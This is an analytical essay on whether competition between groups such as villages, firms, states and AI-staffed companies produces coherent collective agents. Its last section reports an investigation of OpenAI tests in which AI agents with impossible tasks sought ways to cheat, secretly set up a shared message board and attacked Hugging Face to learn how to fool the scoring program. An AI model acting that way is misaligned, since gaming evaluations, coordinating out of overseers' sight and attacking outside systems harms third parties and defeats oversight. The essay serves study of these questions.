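A group can be an agent without a history of competition. Five neighbours can form a committee to repair a bridge, agree on how to settle disagreements, and start acting on their decisions the same afternoon. A history of competition doesn't guarantee agency either. The Nuer expanded by taking land from the Dinka, although no chief or council could decide anything for the Nuer as a whole.

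Competition could still make agents more common. Few authors spell out how, but the argument would have to go roughly like this:

1. Groups differ in coherence, meaning how consistently they form judgements and act on them.
2. Coherent groups win more often than incoherent ones.
3. Groups that descend from the winners, or copy them, become coherent too.
4. These gains outweigh the losses that occur when members turn the group to their own ends.

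If all this is true, coherent groups will become more common, and later rounds of competition can favour groups that are more coherent still.

### How much coherence competition can maintain

Imagine a large region in which some villages have an assembly that decides whether to fight. In each generation, a village with an assembly leaves 20% more successor villages than a village without one, and successors start out with the same form of government. But in a tenth of the villages with assemblies, a few families take over the assembly and use it for their feuds, so the village can no longer decide anything.

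When few villages have assemblies, the share that do grows by about 8% per generation (1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08). The growth slows as more of their rivals also have assemblies, and it stops when 40% of villages have one. If families took over more than one assembly in six per generation, assemblies would die out even though villages with them win more often.

People can also set up an assembly because they think it would be useful. Suppose that 5% of the villages without an assembly set one up this way each generation. The table shows the share of villages that end up with assemblies.

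| | Nobody sets up new assemblies | 5% of other villages set one up |
|---|---|---|
| **No competition between villages** | 0% | 33% |
| **Competition between villages** | 40% | 58% |

With these invented numbers, design alone produces nearly as many coherent groups as competition alone. Finding many coherent groups is therefore weak evidence that competition produced them. To judge whether it did, we need to know how often groups fail, what their successors inherit, and how many groups became coherent without pressure from rivals.

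### Do markets make firms behave like single agents?

Business firms are a good test because they compete openly and many fail. Economists have also debated a version of the question for decades. In *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research*, the economist Sidney Winter (2016) criticises textbooks for treating a firm as a "unitary rational actor", which behaves as one rational person with the same preferences would. Real firms contain many people who want different things, so economists need a reason to expect a firm to behave this way, and several have argued that competition provides one.

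Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, made the more modest claim. He argued that when the future is uncertain, "maximise profit" is useless as an instruction, because each option has a range of possible outcomes, and one may have a higher average profit while another has a smaller risk of disaster. But in the market, firms that make profits still survive and those that make losses disappear, whatever their owners were trying to do.

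Alchian compares firms to thousands of travellers who leave Chicago on roads picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so soon only the travellers on that road are still moving, and they look far-sighted. If the petrol stations move to another road, the traffic shifts there too, although no traveller has changed route.

He applies the same reasoning to wages. Suppose an industry has 50 firms with ten workers per machine and 50 with five, so the average is 7.5. Wages rise, and 40 of the firms with ten workers per machine go bankrupt. The average among the survivors falls to about 5.8. The industry has responded to higher wages much as a sensible manager would, but only through selection, since no firm changed its own ratio. A firm that never responds to changes fails the behavioural test of agency.

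In a 1953 passage that *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* quotes, the economist Milton Friedman wrote that a firm's behaviour might come from "habitual reaction, random chance, or whatnot". If it happened to match what a rational, informed maximiser would do, the firm would prosper and expand. Otherwise the firm would tend to lose resources. So economists could treat firms as if they maximised profit. If Friedman is right, firms should come close to passing the behavioural test, even if nobody inside them thinks about maximising anything.

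Friedman (1953) dismissed the objection that business people say they don't make decisions this way. He likened questioning them to asking people in their eighties why they have lived so long. Friedman is right that a manager may not know why her firm succeeded. But whether a firm behaves like an agent depends on what it would do in new circumstances, and its past success is limited evidence of that.

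Suppose a bakery spends 10 on making each cake, and at a price of p it sells 100 − 5p cakes a week. The most profitable price is 15, at which it sells 25 cakes and earns 125. A bakery that simply adds 50% to its costs also charges 15, so it looks like a profit maximiser. Then a café opens across the road, and the bakery can sell only 80 − 5p cakes. The most profitable price is now 13, which would earn 45, but the bakery keeps its 50% markup, charges 15 and earns 25. If that covers the rent, the bakery survives, because it needs only a profit, not the largest possible one. Alchian lists customary markups of this kind among the rules that firms copy from successful rivals.

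Winter examined Friedman's argument in his doctoral dissertation, finished in 1964, using simple models of an industry in which firms evolve. He found that the conclusion depended on several assumptions Friedman had never mentioned. Hodgson (1994), in *Optimisation and Evolution*, describes Winter's aim as identifying the circumstances in which selection could favour maximisers. The bakery example suggests some possible ones. For selection to replace the old price with the better one, at least one bakery has to try charging 13, use its extra profits to grow, and keep its pricing rule as it grows. Demand also has to stay the same long enough for the other bakeries to lose market share.

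If demand changes often, competition might instead favour a bakery that works out its price afresh each time. This case best supports the argument that competition produces agents, because an agent can keep up with market changes that a fixed rule can't. However, constant adjustment also has disadvantages. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* describes research by Pontikes and Barnett on organisations that move into new areas of knowledge. Organisations that moved quickly into an area once everyone knew it was valuable gained less from it in the market than those with a long commitment to it. Changing markets may therefore reward persistence as well as flexibility.

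### What firms inherit and copy

Even if coherent firms outcompete the rest, coherence will spread only if other firms can inherit or copy it. In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*, Winter and Nelson (1982) developed a theory of how firms' abilities and behaviour evolve, in which much of what firms inherit or copy is routines. A routine is a pattern of behaviour that several people carry out together, such as the way a factory handles a late delivery.

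Winter draws on studies of large firms by researchers at what is now Carnegie Mellon University. They found that firms set prices and output through standard procedures and local negotiation, within broad policies set higher up, rather than by comparing all the options each time. The people most concerned with profit are usually at the top, far from most of the decisions that affect it. Winter accepts that good managers may want daily operations to run automatically so that they can attend to other things, and he notes that people design many routines deliberately.

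Hodgson and Knudsen (2004), in *The Firm as an Interactor*, argue that firms are the units on which selection acts and that routines are what gets copied. They set four minimum conditions:

- The firm's routines are very likely to disappear if the firm does.
- The routines are parts of the firm and deal with the outside world through it.
- The firm and the things outside it can usually survive each other's disappearance.
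- The firm's features affect how many copies of its routines there will be.

They conclude that firms meet these conditions. Teams inside firms usually don't, because a team tends to break up when its firm goes bankrupt. The firm doesn't carry its employees' own habits, since people take those with them to their next job.

These conditions make a firm cohesive, because its routines survive or disappear with it, but they don't make it coherent. A company's safety department might decide that a heater is dangerous while its sales department advertises the heater as safe. The company then contradicts itself about its product, but it is still a unit of selection, because all of both departments' routines will disappear if it collapses.

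Copying makes the problem worse. Alchian says firms copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common, such as accounting ratios and advertising policies. Outsiders can see these more easily than they can see how a firm keeps its decisions consistent. Suppose a successful company has a safety committee whose verdict binds the sales department. A rival sets up a safety committee too, but lets its sales department decide what to launch. The rival has copied part of the successful company but become less coherent, because its committee and sales department can now contradict each other.

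Growth by takeover has a similar weakness. Hodgson and Knudsen report that teams and routines seldom survive a merger intact. Takeovers tend to go better when the acquired business is small and the buyer replaces its culture. A large company may therefore buy a small one because it is well run, and then destroy the teams, routines or culture that made it well run.

Coherence spreads more reliably when a firm expands by opening new branches and sends experienced managers to run them. This is closer to the villages that send out settlers with their own assemblies. But the managers may set up the branches carefully because they understand why the original one works, in which case design accounts for much of the coherence that the argument attributes to selection.

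### Does the better-run firm win?

Most studies of whether markets favour productive firms have had to measure productivity by revenue, because researchers rarely know what each firm charges. This can mislead them when prices differ. Suppose two concrete plants have ten workers each. One makes 1,000 tonnes a month and sells them at 8 per tonne, for a revenue of 8,000. The other makes 800 tonnes but has no rival nearby, so it charges 12 per tonne and takes in 9,600. The second plant looks more productive if judged by revenue.

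Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson, in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover and Efficiency*, avoided this problem by studying industries where they could observe prices and quantities separately. Producers that made more with the same resources tended to charge less, so revenue understated their advantage. Technical efficiency and strong demand both helped producers survive, and earlier studies had underestimated the effect of each. New producers also charged lower prices than established ones, which had made them look less productive than they were.

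These results support part of the argument by showing that markets reward firms for doing things well. But they also show that a firm can survive because of demand for its product. That demand may come from good judgement, as when a board chooses the right location or improves a design, or from luck, as when a town happens to grow up around a plant. Efficiency also isn't the same as coherence, since a plant can be efficient because it owns a better machine.

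Luck can also look like good judgement. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the winner of the first toss has lost the lead. After ten years about a hundred pairs will still be playing, and if the players leave the game to their heirs, a dozen or so pairs will still be playing after a thousand years. A company that has lasted a century may have been lucky in the same way. We can't tell without knowing how many companies started and what risks they took.

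Luck of this kind only slows selection. If coherent firms do slightly better on average, they will still become more common when thousands of firms compete for long enough. Luck disrupts selection more when it lasts. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* describes a model by Denrell, Liu and Le Mens in which a firm's results depend on skill and on luck that carries over from one period to the next. If very large strokes of luck are common enough, the best results come increasingly from luck, and selection can work against the most skilled firms.

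Size can protect incoherent firms for even longer. The same article describes Barnett's theory that large organisations have institutional advantages that let them survive when they compete badly. Small organisations lack these advantages, so the ones that survive tend to be strong competitors. Barnett's evidence that large survivors put less competitive pressure on others fits this theory. If he is right, a large company can remain incoherent for years after the same fault would have bankrupted a small one.

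### When leaders take over

When members turn a group to their own ends, they can make it either less or more coherent. If several factions each control part of a company, they may pull it in different directions until it can't carry out any plan. It can then lose out to better-organised rivals. But if one chief executive takes control of everything, the company may become more coherent than before, because it will pursue her goals consistently. It may even gain a competitive advantage because it acts quickly.

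So selection for coherence may produce groups that carry out one person's wishes, which Pettit considers redundant as agents, rather than groups with minds of their own.

Competition also does less than one might expect to limit what a leader can take for herself. Alchian compares the market to a race, in which the fastest runner wins even if they all loaf. Suppose a company could earn 10 million a year and its closest rivals earn 3 million. Its chief executive could spend 6 million on private jets and a failing football club, and the company would still earn more than they do. Stronger rivals would leave her less to spend. But they would have an advantage only if their own leaders took less, and those leaders have the same temptations.

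### States that rarely die

States seem to fit the argument better than firms, because most have a government that can make decisions and an army that can carry them out. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), the political scientist Kenneth Waltz compared states to firms in a market. No government stands above states, so those that neglect their security suffer, and others copy the methods of the most successful. Waltz expected competition to make states more alike, especially in how they fight.

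But he also began by assuming that states are single actors that want at least to survive. He defended this as a simplification that makes the theory workable. So his theory can explain how competition affects agents, but not how states became agents.

The historical record gives the argument only modest support. According to Tanisha Fazal's book *State Death*, half the countries on an 1816 world map no longer exist. In principle, that is enough turnover for selection to have had an effect. However, *State Death in the International System* (Fazal 2004) found only a tenuous relationship between a state's power and its survival. Location had a clearer effect. Buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were significantly more likely to die than other states, because each rival feared that the other would take the territory first.

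Poland illustrates how hard it is to separate the two explanations. For much of the eighteenth century, a single member of its parliament could block any decision, so it was one of the least coherent states in Europe. It also lay between Russia, Prussia and Austria, which divided all of its territory among themselves in three stages, the last in 1795. This does not clearly show competition eliminating an incoherent state, because Poland abolished the veto in 1791 and Russia invaded the following year, with the support of Polish nobles who opposed the reforms. Becoming more coherent did not save Poland, and may have given its neighbours a reason to act before it grew stronger.

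Selection by conquest has been much weaker since 1945. Fazal found that violent state death virtually ceased after that year, which she attributes to an international norm against conquest. She notes that before Russia invaded Ukraine, no country had tried to conquer another recognised country outright for more than 30 years, since Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990.

The norm may not have made states safer everywhere. *The Norm Against Conquest and the Survival of States* (2025) looks only at the developing world and does not find the decline among sovereign states there. It does find one among "territorial contenders", a category that includes more than sovereign states. This is surprising because the norm is supposed to protect sovereign states. The result weakens the norm-based explanation, but it doesn't show that conquest still eliminates states often enough to shape them.

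If states rarely die, competition must work mostly through copying, and states copy piecemeal, as firms do. In the 1870s, Japan modelled its army's general staff on that of Prussia, a successful rival, and made it largely independent of the civilian cabinet. The army became formidable and Japan became more powerful, but the Japanese government could no longer reliably decide whether the country went to war. In 1931, army officers began the conquest of Manchuria without the cabinet's approval.

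### What an agent shaped by competition would want

Even if competition does produce some collective agents, survival may not be their main goal, though Fazal observes that scholars often assume it is the primary goal of states. Selection can favour agents whose goals help them survive without making them want survival above all. People like sugar because the taste led their ancestors to ripe fruit, and they still like it when it rots their teeth.

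Alchian makes the same separation for firms. People in business have varied and conflicting aims, but the market selects firms only for making a profit, whatever their aims. One bakery might aim to be the largest in town, another to preserve an old recipe, and a third to employ the owner's children. All three can survive if pursuing these aims happens to bring in enough money. If conditions change, the first may keep opening branches that lose money, because it still aims to grow even though growth no longer helps it survive.

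Selection doesn't always favour survival. Suppose cautious firms never fail and never grow, while half of all bold firms fail each decade and the other half each split into three bold firms. Bold firms then leave 1.5 successors on average, and cautious firms leave one. If the bold firms' failures are independent of each other, there will be more than 50 times as many bold firms after ten decades, while the number of cautious firms stays the same. Selection therefore favours boldness, although a firm that wanted survival above everything else would choose caution.

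An agent with some foresight will usually still try to survive, because it can't achieve its goals if it no longer exists. But since survival is then a means to those goals, the agent may give it up when something else serves them better. In 1990 East Germany's parliament voted to join West Germany, which ended East Germany as a state. Shareholders likewise vote to sell their company if the price is high enough.

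Members can also have their own reasons for wanting a group to continue. The committee that repaired the bridge has served its purpose once the bridge is sound, but it may carry on if its treasurer draws a salary and wants to keep it.

Selection can favour groups whose goals require ongoing work, without giving any of them the goal of surviving. Suppose 100 towns set up bridge committees, 80 of them to repair a bridge and 20 to keep one in good condition. After ten years the 80 have finished and disbanded, while the 20 are still meeting. Their only goal is still a sound bridge, though someone who looked only at the surviving committees might conclude that they aim to survive.

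## Whether competing organizations staffed by AI would become collective agents

Competing companies with no human staff remain largely a projection. But companies already run large numbers of AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of them at once to test their hacking skills, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI's researchers launched these tests, and people chose each agent's task. Liu (2026), in *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI*, expects agents to work mostly inside existing human organisations. For example, a law firm may use them to review contracts, but its lawyers remain accountable for the advice.

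Falling computing costs could make it affordable to start many automated companies and see which ones survive. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate in *From AGI to ASI* that the computing cost of a fixed amount of AI work will fall at least fourfold a year if recent trends continue. Work that costs $1 million today would then cost about $1,000 or less in five years.

### The case for automated companies as group agents

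Genewein and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, ask how AI might go from matching individual people to outperforming large organisations. In one path they describe, many human-level agents coordinate so closely that they form a group agent in List and Pettit's sense. Their example is a fully automated corporation, which might have beliefs and goals distinct from those of the agents inside it.

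AI agents might coordinate better than people do. A human manager can talk to only a few people, so large companies need layers of management. If each manager supervises ten people, a company of 10,000 workers needs four layers, and news from a worker passes through three people, each of whom may leave something out, before it reaches the top. An AI chief executive could talk to every employee directly. The employees might also share a goal from the start, most obviously if they were all copies of one agent. Alternatively, agents could coordinate with nobody in charge, by buying and selling services among themselves.

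These are good reasons to expect coordination, but coordination isn't enough for agency. A market can allocate every machine to the highest bidder without forming a judgement about whether the machines are safe. And if an AI chief executive makes all the decisions, the company may be an agent only in what Pettit calls the redundant sense. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether a group of copies can be much more intelligent than its members. Human groups are intelligent partly because their members know different things, whereas copies may all know the same things.

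### Shulman's argument from competition

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, explains in more detail why competition might favour unified groups. He considers emulations, hypothetical programs that copy a human brain closely enough to behave like it. He uses "superorganism" to mean a group of related emulations ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims.

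He first argues that an employer could raise productivity by saving an emulation at its most productive moment, copying it for each short job, and deleting the copy afterwards. Suppose an emulation does 12 units of work in its best hour but averages 6 an hour over a day that includes tiredness and sleep. An employer who always starts from the saved version gets twice as much work from the same computers. The employer could also train thousands of copies in different ways, keep the best and delete the rest. Emulations that cared about their own survival would try to escape, but members of a superorganism would accept deletion.

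Deleting copies would also keep the group's values uniform. Copies start with the same loyalties, but these may change as the copies have different experiences. If a fresh copy soon replaces each one, their values have little time to diverge.

Shulman then considers a competitive market, where an extra worker costs only the rent of a computer, so the number of copies grows until the rent is as high as the wage. Suppose ordinary emulations earn 10 an hour and the rent has reached 10. If members of a superorganism earn 12, they can offer 11 for the same computers, and ordinary emulations can no longer afford to run.

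A government could ban superorganisms, but Shulman expects that countries allowing them would outgrow countries that banned them. Countries with superorganisms might also be more willing to fight. If a war would destroy the enemy but kill 90% of the attackers, people who care about their own lives would see it as a disaster, but a superorganism could replace its dead with new copies.

He allows one main exception, a "singleton", meaning a single authority strong enough to control competition everywhere. Superorganisms might make a singleton easier to create, and so help end the competition that produced them, because rival powers could inspect each other with joint teams of copies that each side trusted.

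Shulman's case is theoretical and depends heavily on intense competition. If the rent were 8 instead of 10, ordinary emulations could survive alongside the superorganisms, just as the bakery with the wrong price survived because it still made some profit. The argument also concerns digital people, most of whom would want to go on living. Shulman's talk *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* (2010) extends the argument to intelligent software in general and compares the resulting groups to social insects. But AI systems that don't come from human brains may not mind deletion. If so, willingness to be deleted would give no group an advantage over its rivals.

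Even if Shulman is right, self-sacrifice and uniform values are not enough for group agency in List and Pettit's sense. Honeybee workers die defending their colony, but the colony has no record of judgements to keep consistent. Shulman's superorganisms would come closer to Okasha's unity of purpose, because their members would all work towards the same aims.

### Whether a company of copies is a clonal group

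Copies of one AI model have the same weights, which are the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds to any input. If we treat the weights as genes, a company staffed by one model is a clonal group, so no version of the weights can spread inside it at the expense of another. The company can also move all its agents to a new model on the same day. It therefore avoids the problem of the animals with the inferior alarm call, which couldn't switch to a better call one at a time.

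But an agent's behaviour also depends on its instructions, notes, tools and past actions, and copies can differ in all of these. As with village customs, relatedness can differ from trait to trait, so it may be 1 for weights and 0 for notes. If agents copy one another's notes, a habit can spread through the company whether or not it helps the company.

Identical weights don't guarantee consistent judgements either. If three copies have read different reports about a product, their majority votes can contradict one another, as the three human managers' votes did.

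Copies could avoid this by sharing all their reports, after which they would probably agree. But the company's judgement would then be whatever any one copy would conclude from the same evidence, so we wouldn't need to treat the company as a separate agent. Treating it as one becomes more informative when the company has more evidence than one copy can take in at once. Genewein and colleagues mention that a group could overcome this limit by dividing up the work.

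Agents can have different roles without dividing the company. One might write advertisements while another checks them for false claims, and together they might serve the company better than either could alone. Using models from different suppliers could cause more conflict. A supplier paid each time its model runs would profit if its agents requested more checks than the company needed. Agents that did this would still work mostly for the company but partly for the supplier, much as an ant infected with a fluke sometimes serves the parasite instead of its colony.

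### What automated companies could pass on

Human firms copy each other badly, because outsiders can't see most of what makes a firm successful. An automated company could in principle copy itself completely, including its models' weights, instructions, notes and rules for making decisions. An owner could make ten copies of a company, change one rule in each, and later copy the most successful version. McShea's objection that societies seldom reproduce would largely not apply to companies that could be duplicated in an afternoon.

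Selection also needs the companies to differ. Suppose ten companies all rent the same model from one supplier, and the best-run company takes over the whole market. The share of companies using that model stays at 100%, so competition has not affected which model is common, though it can still spread the winner's decision rules. If five companies use one model and five use another, competition can make one of the models more common. But that model may have spread only because the winning company also had better rules, just as the punishment of deserters spread with the stone granaries.

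The owner's role makes it harder to tell where a company's goals come from. An owner who copies the most profitable company each year is like a farmer who breeds from the cows that give the most milk. The companies will get better at making money for the owner, but not necessarily at anything else. The owner could also instruct every agent to maximise profit. The company might then behave like a single agent from its first day, without competition having made it one. Competition could still affect which owners' designs became common, as it did with the villages' canal reforms.

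### Selection inside the company

Even a company that starts with identical agents can create competition among them by choosing which to keep, copy or retrain. Suppose a team of ten agents answers customers' questions. If every agent takes questions as they come, each answers 20 a day and the team answers 200. If one agent passes the hard questions to its colleagues, it answers 30, but its colleagues together answer 15 fewer, so the team answers 195.

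If the company copies the notes of its top-scoring agent to all the others, every agent soon passes on the hard questions, and the team answers only 150. Selecting on individual results has made the team perform worse. If the company instead gave all agents the same score, based on the team's total, no agent's notes could spread by making its colleagues look worse. This would repress competition within the team, as policing does in a honeybee colony. But the company could then no longer find the best notes by comparing agents' scores within a team, so it would have to compare whole teams.

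Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, extends the Price equation to organisations that employ both people and AI systems:

w̄Δπ̄ = Cov(w_group, π_group) + E[Cov(w_human, π_human)] + E[Cov(w_AI, π_AI)] + E[Cov(w_human, π_AI)] + E[Cov(w_AI, π_human)]

Here π is performance, such as accuracy or output, and w is fitness, meaning how much something's influence will grow. For people, fitness might mean promotions and pay. For AI systems, it might mean how often the organisation uses them, how much computing power they get and how often they are updated. The first term measures whether better-performing groups grow more. The second measures whether better-performing people gain more influence than their colleagues, and the third measures whether better-performing AI systems are used more than others in the same group. The fourth measures whether influential people work with better AI systems,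 and the fifth measures whether widely used AI systems work with better people.

Separating fitness from performance is useful because what spreads is not always what performs best. Harré notes that an organisation might limit its use of a powerful AI system because of safety concerns, so the best performer would not spread. In the example of the ten agents, the company measures performance badly, so a habit that lowers the team's output spreads.

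The last two terms are harder to justify as parts of the sum. Suppose a company employs Dana and Eli, who both score 5 for performance. Dana works with an AI system that scores 8, and Eli with one that scores 6. The company promotes Dana, so her fitness is 1.5 and Eli's is 0.5, but it keeps using the two AI systems equally, so each has a fitness of 1. Average performance is 6 both before and after we weight all four by fitness. But the fourth term is +0.5 and the others are zero, so the equation wrongly predicts an increase. If Dana's promotion led the company to use her AI system more, the third term would already include that effect.

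Harré's cross terms could still describe how a company pairs people with AI systems, but they don't enter the equation as separate causes of change. He leaves open how to measure them in real organisations. In a company without human staff, every term that refers to people would disappear, leaving only selection between groups and selection among the AI systems inside them.

Harré also argues that rules that align AI systems with human values will spread if they make organisations fitter. This is plausible for a rule that stops agents from sabotaging each other, but less so for one that protects outsiders and puts the organisation at a disadvantage, since competition would favour companies without it unless a regulator or customers punished those companies.

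### How well teams of agents work together

Shulman's argument assumes that groups gain a lot from working together. Liu investigates when AI agents gain from it. He calls a team of agents a "partial organizational analogue", because it divides work and follows routines as a human organisation does, but without trust, careers or moral responsibility. The agents coordinate through the information they pass to one another in instructions, shared records and checks. Every time one agent hands work to another, some of that information may get lost, and checking the result takes time.

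Liu simulated 8,000 office tasks done by agents organised in seven ways. Teams that copied human committees did worst, with quality scores 42 points below those of a single agent. The best teams kept a shared record of evidence or changed their structure to suit each task. But Liu built penalties for handing over work into the simulation, so its results partly reflect his assumptions.

He also ran real AI models on a few tasks in software repair, legal review and answering questions about long documents. The table shows the averages for the commercial models, with 12 runs for each way of organising the work. Efficiency combines quality and the chance of success, reduced according to the computing, coordinating and checking required.

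| | Quality | Handoffs per run | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 92.0 | 0 | 81.4 |
| Fixed sequence of agents | 89.0 | 3 | 39.9 |
| Shared record | 94.1 | 4 | 45.1 |
| Structure chosen for each task | 92.6 | 2.75 | 53.6 |

Agents with a shared record did slightly better work than a single agent, but at a much higher cost. With so few runs, the difference in quality could be due to chance. The tasks were also small, and the models were not the most capable available, so the results may not hold for work that takes many days. Still, they raise a possibility that arguments for automated group agents tend to omit. If one agent can do a job more cheaply than a team, competition may favour companies with a single agent over companies that are collective agents.

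Liu also warns that copies of one model provide less of a check on each other than they seem to. Suppose each agent is wrong 10% of the time. If three agents err independently, a majority will be wrong only 2.8% of the time. If they are copies that always make the same mistakes, the majority will be wrong 10% of the time, the same as a single agent. So the uniformity that makes a company resemble a clonal group can also make it worse at forming judgements.

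### The agents that shared a message board

In OpenAI's tests in July 2026, AI agents worked together without being asked to. Each agent was supposed to work in isolation on its own task, which involved exploiting flaws in software, but mistakes in the test made some tasks impossible. According to METR, agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, found a way to leave messages for one another, and set up a shared message board. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could fool it.

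Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. They couldn't read nearly that much themselves, so they gave much of the work to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove information from the report, though METR says the report notes any removal that was important to its conclusions.

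The agents worked like an organisation in several ways. One agent took over another's research and assigned parts of it to others, who passed on some of the work. While active, that agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Agents developed rules about who was in charge of a shared resource and when others could veto a plan. In one team, the agent in charge of a file stopped responding when the file went missing. A second agent looked at how the team had handled an earlier case, announced a deadline for objections, and replaced the file when nobody objected. When the first agent returned, it thanked the second and accepted the change.

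Customs also spread. One agent set up a mailbox for messages to itself, but nobody used it. A few hours later another agent had the same idea, apparently independently. This time other agents started using the mailbox, and at least one set up its own after seeing an example. On 13 July, agents began signing messages to prove who had sent them, and a later group of agents found the board and adopted the practice. Customs among agents, like those in a village, can therefore outlast whoever started them.

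Some agents also took risks for the others by running experiments that could ruin their own chances of passing the test but might reveal something useful to the rest. METR thinks the agents achieved things this way that even a very long-lived agent would probably not have managed alone. This is a reason not to generalize too far from Liu's small tasks, where a single agent was most efficient.

But the agents that made these sacrifices often had little to lose. The recruits were usually agents with little time left, and in one message a recruiter argued that the agent it was recruiting had already lost its chance of a valid score. The agent that first proposed one kind of experiment prepared to run it, then called it off just before finishing because it might fail its own task. Members of Shulman's superorganisms would not put their own results first in this way.

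Coordination also broke down fairly often. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, then went ahead when nobody answered. Others ignored requests to wait or changed files that another agent was relying on. These agents were mostly very similar. Ryan Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that one internal OpenAI model was the main one involved, and that a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. Similarity may have helped them communicate, since they often understood messages that seemed to leave out essential information. But they still had separate tasks to pass, and those tasks sometimes brought them into conflict.

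Whether the 1,200 agents formed a collective agent depends on which test we use. They widely shared a mistaken belief that the scoring program would check how they had found their answers, and this belief guided the work of hundreds of agents for days. They also had a common aim and acted on it. However, List and Pettit require the group itself to have beliefs and aims, and to act on them. The board had no regular way to settle disagreements or to make the agents stick to a decision. The small team that replaced its missing file came closer to being a group agent than the board as a whole.

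The behavioural test of Jørgensen and colleagues is whether treating the group as one agent with one goal would predict how it responds to changes. Some evidence suggests it would. When an agent confirmed a way to get data from Hugging Face, hundreds of others left their projects to join in, and more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the time took part. But agents with the same training and the same problem might all make the same choice without forming a group, just as every deer in a herd runs from a wolf. METR found that many joined because they expected the research to be useful and were inclined to help their peers. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to change some agents' tasks or cut some of them off from the board and see whether the rest adjusted as parts of a single agent would, which nobody did during the attack.

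Competition between groups did not produce this cooperation. OpenAI scored each agent on its own task, and there was no population of rival boards that grew or died out according to how well their members did. Agents had set up another board about five hours before the main one, which soon became much more popular, but METR gives no sign that this was because its users got better results. Training may have encouraged agents to help one another, which would explain why they cooperated without any history of competition between groups, but the investigators did not study how the behaviour arose in training. Competition could begin to shape customs like the mailboxes and signatures if many boards had different customs and new boards copied the ones whose members did best.
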